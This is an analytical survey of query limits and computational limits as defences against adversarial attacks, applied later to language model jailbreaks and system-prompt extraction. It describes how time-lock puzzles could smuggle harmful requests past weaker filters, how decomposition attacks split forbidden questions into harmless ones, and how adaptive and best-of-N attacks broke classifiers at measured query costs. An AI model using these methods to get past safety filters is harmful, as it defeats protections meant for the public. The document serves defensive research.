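The proof turns attacks into puzzles. For a trained classifier and an ordinary input, it expresses the question "is there a permitted change to the input that makes this classifier wrong?" as a logical formula. Any solution to the formula is a successful attack. If only unbounded attackers can find some of these attacks, then some formulas have solutions that no efficient algorithm can find. Combining many such formulas gives puzzles that almost always have a solution but efficient algorithms almost never solve.

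If P equalled NP, efficient algorithms could solve all these puzzles. Proving such a gap without any assumption would therefore prove that P and NP differ, which is still an open problem. Until someone settles it, a defence based on limited computation has to rely on an unproved assumption.

The formula contains a full description of the classifier, so this argument applies to attackers who can see the model. If the attacker can only send queries, a gap doesn't require a hard problem. In the network with a hidden random password, for example, no amount of computation reduces the number of queries needed to find the password. Secrecy can therefore replace an unproved assumption, as long as the secret stays hidden and queries stay limited.

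### Data on which efficient attacks always work

Two of the same researchers had already found a large family of tasks where limiting the attacker's computation fails as a defense. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) studies inputs made of *n* independent parts, such as random bits, and measures a change by the number of parts altered (the Hamming distance). Unless the classifier is nearly perfect, concentration of measure implies that almost every such input is within about √*n* changes of an error, and the paper gives an efficient way to find these errors.

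Their attacker works through the input one part at a time. At each part, the attacker estimates the chance of ending at an error if the remaining parts were drawn at random. If some value of the current part would raise this chance by at least about 1/√*n*, the attacker uses that value. If the part's actual value would lower the chance by that much, the attacker replaces it. Otherwise, the attacker leaves the part unchanged. Each replacement gains about 1/√*n*, and a probability can't exceed 1, so about √*n* replacements are enough.

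The attack works on any classifier for such data, however the provider trained it. The attacker only needs to query the model, know the correct answers and draw random inputs. To raise the error rate from μ to ρ, the attacker has to change on average at most

(2/μ) × √(*n* × ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

parts. If an input has a million independent bits and the classifier gets 10% of inputs wrong, changing about 46,000 bits, or fewer than 5%, raises the error rate to 99%.

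For more accurate classifiers, this bound soon exceeds the size of the input. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) improved the attack so that the number of changes depends only on the logarithm of 1/μ. The running time is still polynomial in 1/μ, so the attack is efficient unless errors are extremely rare.

An efficient attack in this sense can still take an enormous number of queries. In the example with a million bits, the 2018 proof requires estimates accurate to better than μ/*n*, or one in ten million. Estimating a 10% chance to that precision takes about 10^13 random queries, and the attacker needs at least one estimate for each bit, so the attack as analysed would take about 10^19 queries per input. A query limit would easily stop it, although a better attack may need far fewer queries.

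Etesami and colleagues also show that, on some of these tasks, an attacker who has to choose all queries in advance needs exponentially many, while an adaptive attacker needs only polynomially many. This is a reason for caution about guarantees against non-adaptive attackers, such as the one Shi and colleagues proved for their random class codes.

The attack assumes that the parts of an input are independent, so it does not contradict the signature construction, in which the signature depends on the rest of the input. The pixels of a photograph aren't independent either, so neither result settles whether limiting computation could protect an image classifier.

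### Bloom filters, where both limits work

The two limits are easiest to compare on a Bloom filter, which is much simpler than a neural network. A Bloom filter stores a list in less memory by allowing some errors. It always returns "yes" for items on the list and occasionally for others. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, give the example of a mail system that stores its approved senders this way. A spammer can open accounts, see which ones get through, and use the results to predict which other addresses the filter will accept by mistake.

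In their security test, the attacker may even choose the list. The attacker then makes *t* adaptive queries and tries to name a new address that the filter will pass by mistake. The filter is secure if the attacker succeeds with probability at most ε, the error rate the filter guarantees without an attacker.

Without an attacker, a filter for *n* addresses with error rate ε needs about *n* × log2(1/ε) bits of memory. For a million addresses and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Naor and Yogev construct a filter that needs on the order of *n* × log2(1/ε) + *t* bits and is secure against an attacker with *t* queries and unlimited computation. The proof relies on no unproved assumption.

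The filter stores a short random fingerprint of each address. It stays secure only if an attacker who has seen *t* answers still can't predict the fingerprint of a new address. A function that behaves randomly for *t* answers takes about *t* bits to describe, so each additional query requires roughly one more bit of memory. Theorem 1 of Głuch and Urbanke has a similar limit, since it can never guarantee security against more queries than the model has bits.

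Ignoring constants, security against a billion queries would take about 125 megabytes. Storing the addresses exactly, at 20 bytes each, would take 20 megabytes and produce no errors. In this example, it makes no sense to design for protection against more than about 150 million queries.

Every Bloom filter that saves a worthwhile amount of memory eventually fails against an attacker with unlimited computation. The attacker queries random addresses, searches for a memory content that fits all the answers, and uses it to make a copy of the filter in which to look for errors. If the filter doesn't change its memory between queries, this takes on the order of *m*/ε queries, where *m* is the memory in bits. For the filter with 10 million bits, that is about 10 billion queries. Naor and Yogev's construction guarantees security only up to about 10 million queries with that much memory. They leave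 open where the true limit lies between these two numbers.

Against efficient attackers, the solution needs far fewer resources. The filter first scrambles each address with a secret key, using a cipher such as AES, and then stores or looks up the scrambled version. The scrambled form of a new address looks random to the attacker, so earlier answers don't help predict whether it will pass. A 128-bit key protects against any feasible number of queries. This holds even if the attacker sees the rest of the filter's memory, as long as the key remains secret. In Naor and Yogev's tests, the secure filter took 4.5 to 4.9 milliseconds per 100,000 operations, compared with 3.0 to 3.4 for the fastest insecure one.

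This protection requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on them, but nobody has proved that they exist. Naor and Yogev prove that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient attacker can break any worthwhile Bloom filter by using its answers to find a memory state that would produce them.

For Bloom filters, limiting computation is clearly better if one accepts the assumption. But the method doesn't work for ordinary classifiers. A Bloom filter can scramble its inputs because similar addresses need not get similar answers. An image classifier relies on the similarity between images to recognise new ones, and scrambling would destroy that similarity. If the classifier unscrambled the image first, it would make the same errors as it would without scrambling.

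### Filters that are weaker than the model

Computational hardness can also help the attacker. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes a learning task where an attacker uses encryption to create inputs that fool every efficient defender. It proves that any task with an attack of this kind implies a form of cryptography.

For language models, the defender may be the one short of computation. Providers often use a filter to block harmful prompts before they reach the model. The filter has to use less computation than the model to avoid adding too much cost and delay. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that this difference in computation can be enough to let an attacker get harmful prompts past the filter.

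Ball and colleagues' proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. An attacker can create such a puzzle quickly. If the model has enough time to open the puzzle but the filter doesn't, the attacker can hide a harmful request from the filter. Ball and colleagues prove that the attacker can also make the resulting prompts look like an ordinary user's. If time-lock puzzles exist, a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the two apart, so it can't block the attacker's prompts without also blocking harmless ones.

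The theorem shows only that some models have this weakness. The model in the proof looks for hidden puzzles and carries out the requests inside them, and Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived. The final version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), argues that an outside body without access to the model's weights needs a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a reasonable argument about regulators, but a provider only needs a filter that works for its own model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that any safety system with less computation than the model will always have vulnerabilities, which goes further than the theorem.

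The theorem about prompts would not apply to a filter with as much computation as the model, but running such a filter would add a lot of computation. Checking the model's answers instead does not always work either. Ball and colleagues prove that even a filter with more computation than the model can miss harmful answers if recognising the harm takes still more computation.

A query limit would not protect the model in the proof, because the attacker already knows how to write a prompt that the model will act on and succeeds with the first query. Against a real model, the attacker may need trial and error to find which disguised requests it can read and will answer. A query limit can slow that search, but it can't make up for a filter that fails to recognise the prompt once the attacker has found it.

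### How the two limits compare

| | Limited queries | Limited computation |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved assumption | None about computation | One-way functions or other hard problems |
| What must stay secret | The model and the chance details of its training | A key, in the constructions that work |
| Who enforces the limit | The provider | The cost of computing |
| Does use weaken the protection? | Yes, every informative answer does | No, but a better algorithm can break it |
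| Effect of one more secret bit | At most about one more guaranteed query in the constructions above | Up to twice as much work to guess the key |

The last row shows the main reason cryptographers prefer to limit computation. A provider can make a key infeasible to guess by adding a few dozen bits, and can easily replace it if it leaks. If a model's weights leak, the provider has to train a new model whose errors are different enough that attacks developed on the old one fail against it.

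A proved minimum number of queries holds no matter how clever the attacker's algorithm is. But the proof still depends on assumptions about how the provider trained the model and what the attacker knows, and these can be wrong too.

For today's image classifiers and language models, the choice is mostly theoretical, because nobody has shown how to make their errors computationally hard to find. An attacker who has the weights can often find adversarial examples with modest computation. Limiting queries at least makes it harder for attackers without the weights to get the information they need.

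A provider can also combine the two limits. For example, the universal defence of Głuch and Urbanke divides the input space into random cells, which could take an enormous number of random bits to describe. The provider could generate pseudorandom bits from a 128-bit key instead. An efficient attacker couldn't tell these from truly random bits, so any guarantee that holds for truly random cells would hold almost unchanged against that attacker. The key would save memory, but it would not increase the number of queries the defence can withstand.

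## How much can a language model's answers reveal before a query limit stops helping?

Theorem 1 gives a minimum number of yes-or-no answers that an attacker needs. A language model replies in text, and one reply can carry far more than one bit, so an attacker may need far fewer queries than the theorem suggests.

### Counting with longer answers

In the proof of Theorem 1, *q* yes-or-no answers lead to at most 2^*q* end points. If an answer carries *b* bits instead, it has 2^*b* possible values, and *q* queries lead to at most 2^(*bq*) end points. The rest of the proof stays the same, so the minimum becomes *b* times smaller:

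*q* ≥ log2((1 − κ)/*p*) / *b*

*p* is the largest share of possible models on which any fixed attack succeeds, and κ is the permitted probability of failure. If a filter sorts mail into four folders instead of two, each answer carries two bits instead of one, so an attacker who needed at least 10 queries now needs at least 5.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 300-token reply can carry up to about 5,000 bits. For the filter with 1,000 magic words, such replies would reduce the minimum from 4,500 queries to one. A reduction this large is plausible, since a filter that explained its decisions by listing the words it looks for could reveal hundreds of them at once.

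Some services also return the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026), users of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini could get the top 20 probabilities for each token, while GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude provided none. Twenty probabilities, each precise to 10 bits, would add 200 bits per token.

The length of a reply is a very pessimistic measure of what it reveals, because most of the text is predictable or has nothing to do with the model's weaknesses. A standard refusal, for example, reveals little except that the prompt failed. Mutual information is a more realistic measure. It is the average number of bits by which an answer reduces the attacker's uncertainty about a secret, and it can't exceed the attacker's initial uncertainty. An answer can therefore reveal at most one bit about a yes-or-no secret,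 however long it is.

### A claimed minimum for language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use mutual information to propose a minimum for attacks on language models. Suppose each answer reveals at most *I* bits about a target *T*, and the attacker accepts an error probability of ε. They claim that the attacker needs at least

*N* ≥ log2(1/ε) / *I*

queries. The paper was a Spotlight at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where both work, presents the result as a ruler for how fast any attacker could succeed.

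The formula fails in the simplest case. Suppose *T* is a yes-or-no secret with both values equally likely, and one answer reveals it completely. Then *I* is 1 bit, and one query is enough for any ε. But the formula requires seven queries for an error of 1% and 20 for an error of one in a million.

It also fails when the answers are unreliable:

| How often each answer is right | Information per answer | Accepted error | Claimed minimum | Queries that are enough |
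|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit | 1% | 7 | 1 |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 10% | 7 | 1 |
| 60% of the time | 0.029 bits | 1% | 229 | About 130 |

In the last row, the attacker collects independent answers and takes a majority vote. An attacker who stops as soon as one answer leads the other by 12 needs only about 59 queries on average. Kaneko and Baldwin use this kind of sequential test to argue that an attacker can reach their minimum, but here the test needs far fewer queries than that supposed minimum.

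The mistake in Kaneko and Baldwin's proof is in the last step. By Fano's inequality, a standard result, the answers must reveal in total at least the initial uncertainty about the secret minus the uncertainty that remains at an error rate of ε. They argue that the remaining uncertainty is less than log2(1/ε), and conclude that the answers must reveal at least log2(1/ε). This doesn't follow, and it can't be true of a yes-or-no secret, which has only one bit to reveal. The final version in the conference proceedings still contains this step.

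For an evenly balanced yes-or-no secret, the correct minimum number of queries is (1 − *h*(ε))/*I*, where *h*(ε) is the uncertainty that remains at an error rate of ε. This is 0.92/*I* at an error rate of 1% and almost exactly 1/*I* at one in a million, so requiring more certainty barely raises the guaranteed minimum.

The claimed formula can still serve as a rough estimate. If every answer is a weak, independent clue to the same secret, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of answers, so the attacker needs a number of queries that grows with log(1/ε). But a provider can't treat that estimate as a guarantee, because the attacker may find a query that reveals more.

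*Spore* (2026), which describes an attack that extracts private information from language models, uses the same framework. It notes that a reply of several tokens can reveal more than one bit, and reports a rate above one bit per query for GPT-5.4. Its reference limit of 1.5 bits comes from experiments rather than a proof, so it may not hold for attacks that no one has tried.

### Secrets with many possible values

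Kaneko and Baldwin also give a formula for a secret with *K* equally likely values:

*N* ≥ ((1 − ε) × log2 *K* − 1) / *I*

This version follows from Fano's inequality under the paper's assumptions. For a 1,000-bit secret, *K* is 2^1000. If the attacker accepts a 10% chance of error and each answer reveals one bit, the minimum is 0.9 × 1,000 − 1, or 899 queries. If each answer reveals 100 bits, the minimum is nine.

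For a yes-or-no secret, the same formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. For large *K*, Kaneko and Baldwin simplify the formula to log2(1/ε)/*I*. The simplified version is valid in that case, but its guarantee is much weaker. For the 1,000-bit secret, it guarantees a minimum of four queries instead of 899.

A real example of such a secret is a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. If an attacker can get the model to repeat these instructions, one long reply may reveal all of them.

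The formula for *K* values also assumes that, once the secret is fixed, the answers are independent and follow the same distribution. An adaptive attacker can break this assumption by using early answers to find queries that reveal more. Suppose a chatbot releases a 1,000-bit secret to anyone who enters a random 10-bit passphrase, and also answers yes-or-no questions about the passphrase. At the start, no query reveals more than one bit on average, because a guess at the passphrase has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of releasing the secret. With *I* at one bit, the formula gives a minimum of 908 queries to learn both the passphrase and the secret. But the attacker can learn the passphrase in 10 queries and get the secret with the eleventh.

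Against an adaptive attacker, *I* must therefore be the most that an answer could reveal to someone who already knows all the earlier answers. The number of bits in the reply is always a safe value for *I*, but for long replies it is so large that the minimum number of queries drops back to almost zero.

### Is a jailbreak the inference of a hidden value?

Stealing a system prompt means learning a hidden value. For jailbreaks, Kaneko and Baldwin define *T* as whether the model's reply is harmful, but the formula for inferring *T* doesn't measure how hard it is to get a harmful reply. An attacker who reads a refusal knows the value of *T* and still has no jailbreak. Another attacker might copy a working prompt from the internet and succeed on the first query without inferring anything.

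*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) separates the two goals. A "security adversary" tries to force the model to produce a forbidden output, while an "inferential adversary" tries to learn something forbidden from its outputs, which may all be permitted. The paper puts jailbreaks in the first group. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction for text a model has memorised. A copyright holder may object when a model prints a famous book, even though the text is not secret.

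The search for a jailbreak can be treated as inference in which the hidden value is the set of prompts that work on a particular model. Theorem 1 applies to this search, but the formula for *K* values doesn't, because it assumes that the attacker must identify the whole secret, and here the attacker needs only one prompt from the set. In this case, *p* is the largest share of possible models on which any single prompt works. If *p* is one in a million, the theorem guarantees that an attacker needs at least 20 yes-or-no queries for a 99% chance of finding a working prompt. If each answer can carry 20 bits or more, the minimum it guarantees falls to one query.

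The number of queries an attacker needs can be far higher if failed attempts reveal little, as with the network that hides a password. Suppose every failed prompt got exactly the same refusal. The attacker could then do no better than work through a list prepared in advance, so the chance of success after *q* queries would be at most *q* × *p*. With a *p* of one in a million, an even chance of success would take at least 500,000 queries, whereas the general bound for yes-or-no answers guarantees only 19.

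A useful model can't behave this way, because it has to answer harmless questions. An attacker can send questions that get gradually closer to the forbidden one and see where the refusals begin. A provider can make refusals less informative by using a fixed wording that doesn't identify which part of the prompt caused the problem, but honest users would then find it harder to correct a misunderstanding.

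Liu and colleagues propose a guarantee for memorised text based on an attacker's chance of success instead of the amount of information leaked. Any black-box attacker must need, on average, at least a set number of queries, such as 2^20 (about a million), to make the model produce any protected passage of a given length. Their method estimates this number from the rank of each correct token among the model's possible next tokens, and it allows for repeated attempts, different opening texts and different sampling settings.

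This is closer to what a provider wants to know about jailbreaks. But harmful instructions can take many forms, while a protected passage is a specific text. Liu and colleagues extend their method to approximate matches, which covers small changes in wording but probably not a different explanation of the same procedure.

### What happened when models revealed more

Kaneko and Baldwin tested their formula on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They tried three kinds of attack: extracting a system prompt, jailbreaking the model, and relearning, which means recovering articles that the researchers had trained the model to forget.

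The attacker saw the model's answer alone, with token scores ("logits"), with the model's written reasoning, or with both. Kaneko and Baldwin used two adaptive methods. GCG repeatedly changes a string of tokens attached to the prompt, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt after a refusal. For comparison, a non-adaptive method tried paraphrases without using the model's replies. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries.

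With adaptive attacks, success took the following numbers of queries, in round figures:

| What the attacker saw | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Answers only | About 1,000 |
| Answers and token scores | About 100 |
| The model's full reasoning as well | A few dozen |

Kaneko and Baldwin also estimated how much information, *I*, each query revealed about success. If the number of queries, *N*, is proportional to 1/*I*, a plot of log *N* against log *I* has a slope of −1. For the adaptive attacks, the average slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97. For the non-adaptive attacks, they were between −0.32 and 0.26, as one would expect from an attacker who ignores the replies.

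The paper states that none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1, with *p*-values above 0.05 for all seven models. This is wrong as written, because the paper's table gives 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. However, the table shows the smallest *p*-value from each model's separate tests, so one result of this size could easily be chance, and DeepSeek-R1's average slope of −1.03 is close to the prediction.

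The slopes are weaker evidence for the theory than they appear. Since *T* is calculated from the model's reply, anyone who sees the whole reply can calculate *T* too. The information about *T* should therefore equal the initial uncertainty about whether the query will succeed. If one query in 100 succeeds, this uncertainty is 0.08 bits, and if one in 1,000 succeeds, it is 0.011 bits. A lower success rate therefore reduces *I* and increases *N*. With these two success rates, the slope would be about −1.2 even if the attacker learned nothing from failed attempts.

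The experiment had to estimate *I* with another language model, so its values may differ from this calculation. A slope near −1 would neither show that the leaked information caused the faster attacks nor confirm the factor log2(1/ε) in the formula.

Whether or not the formula is right, the drop from about 1,000 queries to a few dozen suggests that a provider can slow these particular attacks considerably by hiding token scores and reasoning. Attacks also took more queries when Kaneko and Baldwin made the model's output less random.

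### Leakage budgets in differential privacy

Differential privacy, a well-established method from privacy research for limiting what a series of answers reveals, protects the people in a database by adding random noise to every answer. With a leakage limit of ε, adding or removing one person's record multiplies the probability of any particular answer by at most e^ε. In this section, ε is a permitted leak, not an error probability. If ε is 0.01, one person's record changes the probability of any answer by at most about 1%.

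Under the basic composition rule, the leaks from separate answers add up. If one answer can change the probability by a factor of e^ε, *k* answers can together change it by a factor of e^(*k*ε). A total budget of 1 therefore allows 100 answers at 0.01 each, after which the database has to stop answering.

The advanced composition rule gives a better total when there are many answers. Some answers make it look more likely that a person's record is present, and others make it look less likely, so their effects partly cancel out. If one accepts a small probability δ, roughly speaking, that the leak exceeds the limit, the total is

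ε × √(2*k* × ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε × (e^ε − 1)

Under the advanced composition theorem for differential privacy, 10,000 answers with a privacy loss of 0.01 each have a total privacy loss of about 6.3, with δ set to one in a million. The basic rule, which adds up the individual losses, gives 100. With the same settings, a limit of 1 on total privacy loss allows about 340 answers under the advanced theorem, compared with 100 under the basic rule.

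Both rules hold for adaptive attackers, because the limit on each answer applies whatever the attacker has already learned. They provide a way to calculate the permitted number of queries from a proved limit on each answer, which query limits for language models lack. But noise that hardly affects an average over thousands of people could make a written explanation useless.

Differential privacy protects individual records, but a model usually learns harmful knowledge from many documents. So a model trained with differential privacy might reveal almost nothing about whether any one chemistry paper was in its training data and still explain the chemistry.

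Liu and colleagues prove that differential privacy does not limit the extraction of memorised text either. It limits how much a record changes the probability of an output, but that probability may already have been high. They illustrate this with GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on emails from Enron. The model was very likely to produce some email fragments even though fine-tuning had made them only slightly more likely. Fine-tuning had made other fragments enormously more likely, but their probability was still too low for extraction to be a serious risk.

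### Harmless answers that add up

Glukhov and colleagues apply the idea of a leakage budget to harmful knowledge. They consider an attacker who splits a forbidden question into harmless ones and combines the answers. For example, someone who wants to defraud elderly people could ask separately about common scams and about ways to gain a person's trust. No single answer needs to break the rules, so a model that resists every jailbreak could still help the attacker.

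One test used 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that automatic filters had flagged as unsafe. For each, a small language model wrote up to six simpler questions, sent them to a larger model protected by filters, and used the replies to choose an answer. On average, this method extracted more information than a version of PAIR with the same query limit and set off the filters less often. In a smaller experiment in Glukhov and colleagues' 2024 preprint, one attacking model set off the filters 0.34 times per biology question with this method, compared with 1.15 times with PAIR.

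The method has limits. Some of the simpler questions left out context that the larger model needed, and a question about a single fact may not break into useful parts. In such cases, the small model sometimes asked the forbidden question directly.

To measure a leak, Glukhov and colleagues compare the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before and after the queries:

leak = *P*after × log(*P*after / *P*before)

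With natural logarithms, a rise in confidence from 10% to 90% is a leak of 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leak is only 0.02 because the attacker still doesn't believe the answer. In one of the paper's examples, three replies raised the small model's confidence from 10% to 98.5%, a leak of about 2.25.

A defence meets their (*k*, ε) guarantee if the average leak over *k* queries is at most ε. This has to hold for the worst possible choice of queries and for every attacker in a given set, where attackers differ in what they believe beforehand. Checking every combination of queries is impractical, so they start with a limit on single answers. If no single answer leaks more than ε on average, then the total leak from *k* queries chosen in advance is at most

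*k*ε + a term for the dependence between answers

The second term measures how closely each answer is related to the earlier ones, once the answer to the harmful question is fixed. If the answers are then independent, this term is zero and the leaks add up. But the term can also account for the entire leak. Suppose one answer contains a random key and another contains a message encrypted with it. Neither answer alone reveals anything about the message, so ε is zero, but together they reveal it.

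A provider can't easily assume that this term is zero for a language model, because answers about the same subject draw on the same facts, many of which the attacker doesn't know. The term also grows when noisy answers repeat each other, even though the repetition gives the attacker nothing new, so the bound may be far higher than the actual leak.

### Withholding answers at random

Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting the leak from each answer by returning the model's answer only some of the time and an empty reply otherwise. The probability of returning the model's answer is the permitted leak divided by the worst-case leak, or 1 if the permitted leak is larger.

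Suppose a provider allows a total leak of 1 over 100 queries, and the dependence term is zero. Each answer may then leak 0.01 on average. If an unprotected answer leaks 0.5 in the worst case, the provider can leave 0.01/0.5, or 2%, of answers unprotected. An attacker who sends 100 queries gets two unprotected answers on average, which leak at most 0.5 each.

Honest users also get answers only 2% of the time. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the model's expected usefulness falls by the same factor, if an empty reply is worth nothing. A user who keeps repeating a question would need 50 attempts on average to get one answer. The provider could withhold answers only on sensitive subjects, but the attack relies on questions that don't look sensitive.

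In this example, random withholding offers no more protection than a limit of two queries with every answer returned. It may offer less, because the guarantee applies only to the average. About 5% of attackers who send 100 queries would receive five or more real answers, which could leak up to 2.5.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general limit on how useful any defence with this guarantee can be. If the information an honest user wants is closely tied to the harmful answer, the defence has to withhold most of it from both the honest user and the attacker. The provider can be more helpful when the information the honest user wants is largely separate from the harmful answer, or when a response makes the attacker more confident in a harmless conclusion.

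The worst-case leak of 0.5 is an assumption. To establish it, a provider would have to show that it holds for every possible question and every attacker in the set, which experiments can't do. The figure may also be too low, since the three replies that raised the small model's confidence to 98.5% leaked an average of 0.75 each. However, this was a single case, and the guarantee concerns averages.

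The bound for *k* queries also does not cover adaptive attackers. The attack in Glukhov and colleagues' own experiments is adaptive, because the small model sends three questions and then uses the replies to write three more. Differential privacy avoids this gap because its limit on each answer holds whatever the attacker already knows. A provider could require the same kind of limit here, but the worst case would then include an attacker who already has the key and asks for the encrypted message. If that raised the worst-case leak from 0.5 to 2, the provider could let through only 0.5% of answers.

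## How many queries do attacks on language models take in practice?

Nobody has proved a useful minimum number of queries for jailbreaking a deployed language model, so the available numbers come from experiments with particular attacks. They range from about ten queries for small open models to several hundred thousand for some of the best-defended systems.

### Repeated independent attempts

The simplest attack is to keep trying. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a request that it refused earlier. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of the others, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

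1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the probability *p* that a single attempt succeeds is 1 in 10,000, an attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 63% chance within 10,000. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* attempts, or 30,000.

If an attacker only repeats independent attempts, a provider that allows 1,000 queries can keep the attacker's chance of success below 1% by keeping *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, below about 1 in 100,000. To be 95% confident that *p* is that low, a tester would have to make about 300,000 attempts without a single success, and the result would cover only one request and one way of attacking it.

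### Easy and hard requests

Researchers usually test an attack on a set of harmful requests and report the attack success rate, the share of requests that the attack breaks at least once. Some requests are much easier to break than others, so this share rises more slowly than the formula suggests.

Suppose half the requests have a *p* of 1 in 10 and the other half have a *p* of 1 in 10,000. After 100 attempts on each request, the attacker has broken almost all of the first half and about 1% of the second, or just over 50% in total. If every request had the average *p* of about 5%, the attacker would have broken more than 99%.

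After *N* attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with a *p* below about 1/*N*. The unbroken share therefore depends on how many very hard requests the set contains. In many experiments it falls roughly as a power of *N*:

unbroken share ≈ *C* × *N*^(−α)

Here *C* and α are constants that depend on the requests, the attack and the model. If α is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the unbroken share. An attacker who fails on 40% of requests after 100 attempts would then fail on 20% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000.

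### Predicting large attacks from small tests

Running thousands of attempts on every request is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from fewer. The obvious method, putting each request's measured success rate into the formula for independent attempts, underestimates the risk. If a request's true success rate *p* is 1 in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, and the method then predicts that no attack will ever succeed. But an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

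Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how *p* is distributed over the whole set instead. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable constants. They choose the constants that best explain how many attempts succeeded on each request. One of these constants is the α in the power law, which gives a prediction for *N* attempts from a test with *n*:

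unbroken share after *N* = unbroken share after *n* × (*n*/*N*)^α

For example, if 30% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is about 9.5%.

Feng and colleagues tested their prediction method on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two target models and two automated judges. One attack randomly changes letters and capitalisation, another adds text written by a model trained for the purpose, and the third has a reasoning model rewrite the request. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. For the random letter changes on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the true rate was 92.6% according to one judge, while their method predicted 89.4% and the obvious one 77.2%.

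The best attack can depend on the query budget. On GPT-4.1 mini, the random letter changes succeeded on fewer requests than the added text on the first attempt, but on more by the fifteenth. Someone who tried each request only once would have wrongly concluded that the added text was the greater danger.

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the power law is only an approximation. Biroli's model has five constants, which describe how hard the requests are on average, how much a change of wording helps the attacker on average, how much both vary between requests, and how they are related. Under this model, extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law implies. The exponent α therefore rises as attempts accumulate, and the unbroken share falls faster and faster. In one experiment, α rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. The results of Feng and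 colleagues fit this pattern, since nine of their twelve predictions for 1,000 attempts were too low.

Biroli fitted the model to 100 variations of each of 400 harmful requests, with 300 replies per variation, then predicted the results of a separate attack that used 10,000 variations of each request and one reply per variation. Fitting therefore took more replies per request (30,000) than the attack itself (10,000), and the method extrapolates only in the number of variations. For two small Qwen models, the predicted share of requests left unbroken was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.7 for one model and almost 2 for the other, although they had claimed accuracy only up to 1,000 attempts.

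These predictions fail when the set runs out of hard requests. Once the attacker has broken all but the hardest one, only that request's *p* matters, and the unbroken share falls exponentially. With the more lenient of Biroli's two judges, this happened to one model somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli shows that such a drop can come from the limited number of requests, though an earlier paper interpreted it as a change in how the model responds to attack. A set of 400 requests also can't measure an unbroken share below 1 in 400.

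In most experiments, Biroli varied the requests by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an attacker without the weights can't do. Randomly changing letters produced the same pattern. Repeating the same wording also helps, but on the two Qwen models the gains start to shrink after about six to eight repeats.

Under Biroli's model, if two language models are equally hard to break on average, the one whose resistance varies more across harmful requests complies with more of them early but resists a few for much longer. A provider who can limit attackers to a few attempts should therefore prefer a model that resists all harmful requests about equally well.

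### Attacks that learn from failure

Neither method covers adaptive attackers, who use each reply to choose the next query. Suppose a working prompt needs three features, each of which appears in 1 of 100 prompts. Blind attempts then succeed one time in a million, so an attacker needs about 690,000 attempts for an even chance of success. If the replies show when one of the features is right, the attacker can find all three one at a time, in about 300 attempts on average.

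*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks broke 12 recent defences with success rates above 90%, although the original, simpler tests had reported almost no successes. Kaneko and Baldwin's adaptive attacks needed about 1,000 queries when the attacker could see only the model's answers.

Stronger defences can considerably raise the number of queries needed. In February 2026, AISI reported the cost of finding universal jailbreaks with an automated attack for two of the strongest deployed systems: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations with its models, and the filter that checks inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5.

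| Target | Queries | Total cost | Cost per query | Time at one query per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | About 660,000 | About $330 | A twentieth of a cent | 7.6 days |
| GPT-5's input classifier | About 800,000 | About $210 | A fortieth of a cent | 9.3 days |

Query costs this low deter almost nobody. The first attack would cost $100,000 only if each query cost about 15 cents, 300 times what AISI paid. The table excludes labour, which was probably the larger expense. AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help.

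AISI used accounts exempt from bans, and it expects repeated flags would get an ordinary account banned. It also notes that Anthropic designed its system to resist less skilled attackers, who may have smaller query budgets and spend less time on an attack. The test therefore doesn't show that the system fails at its intended purpose, although less skilled attackers can reuse a jailbreak someone else found.

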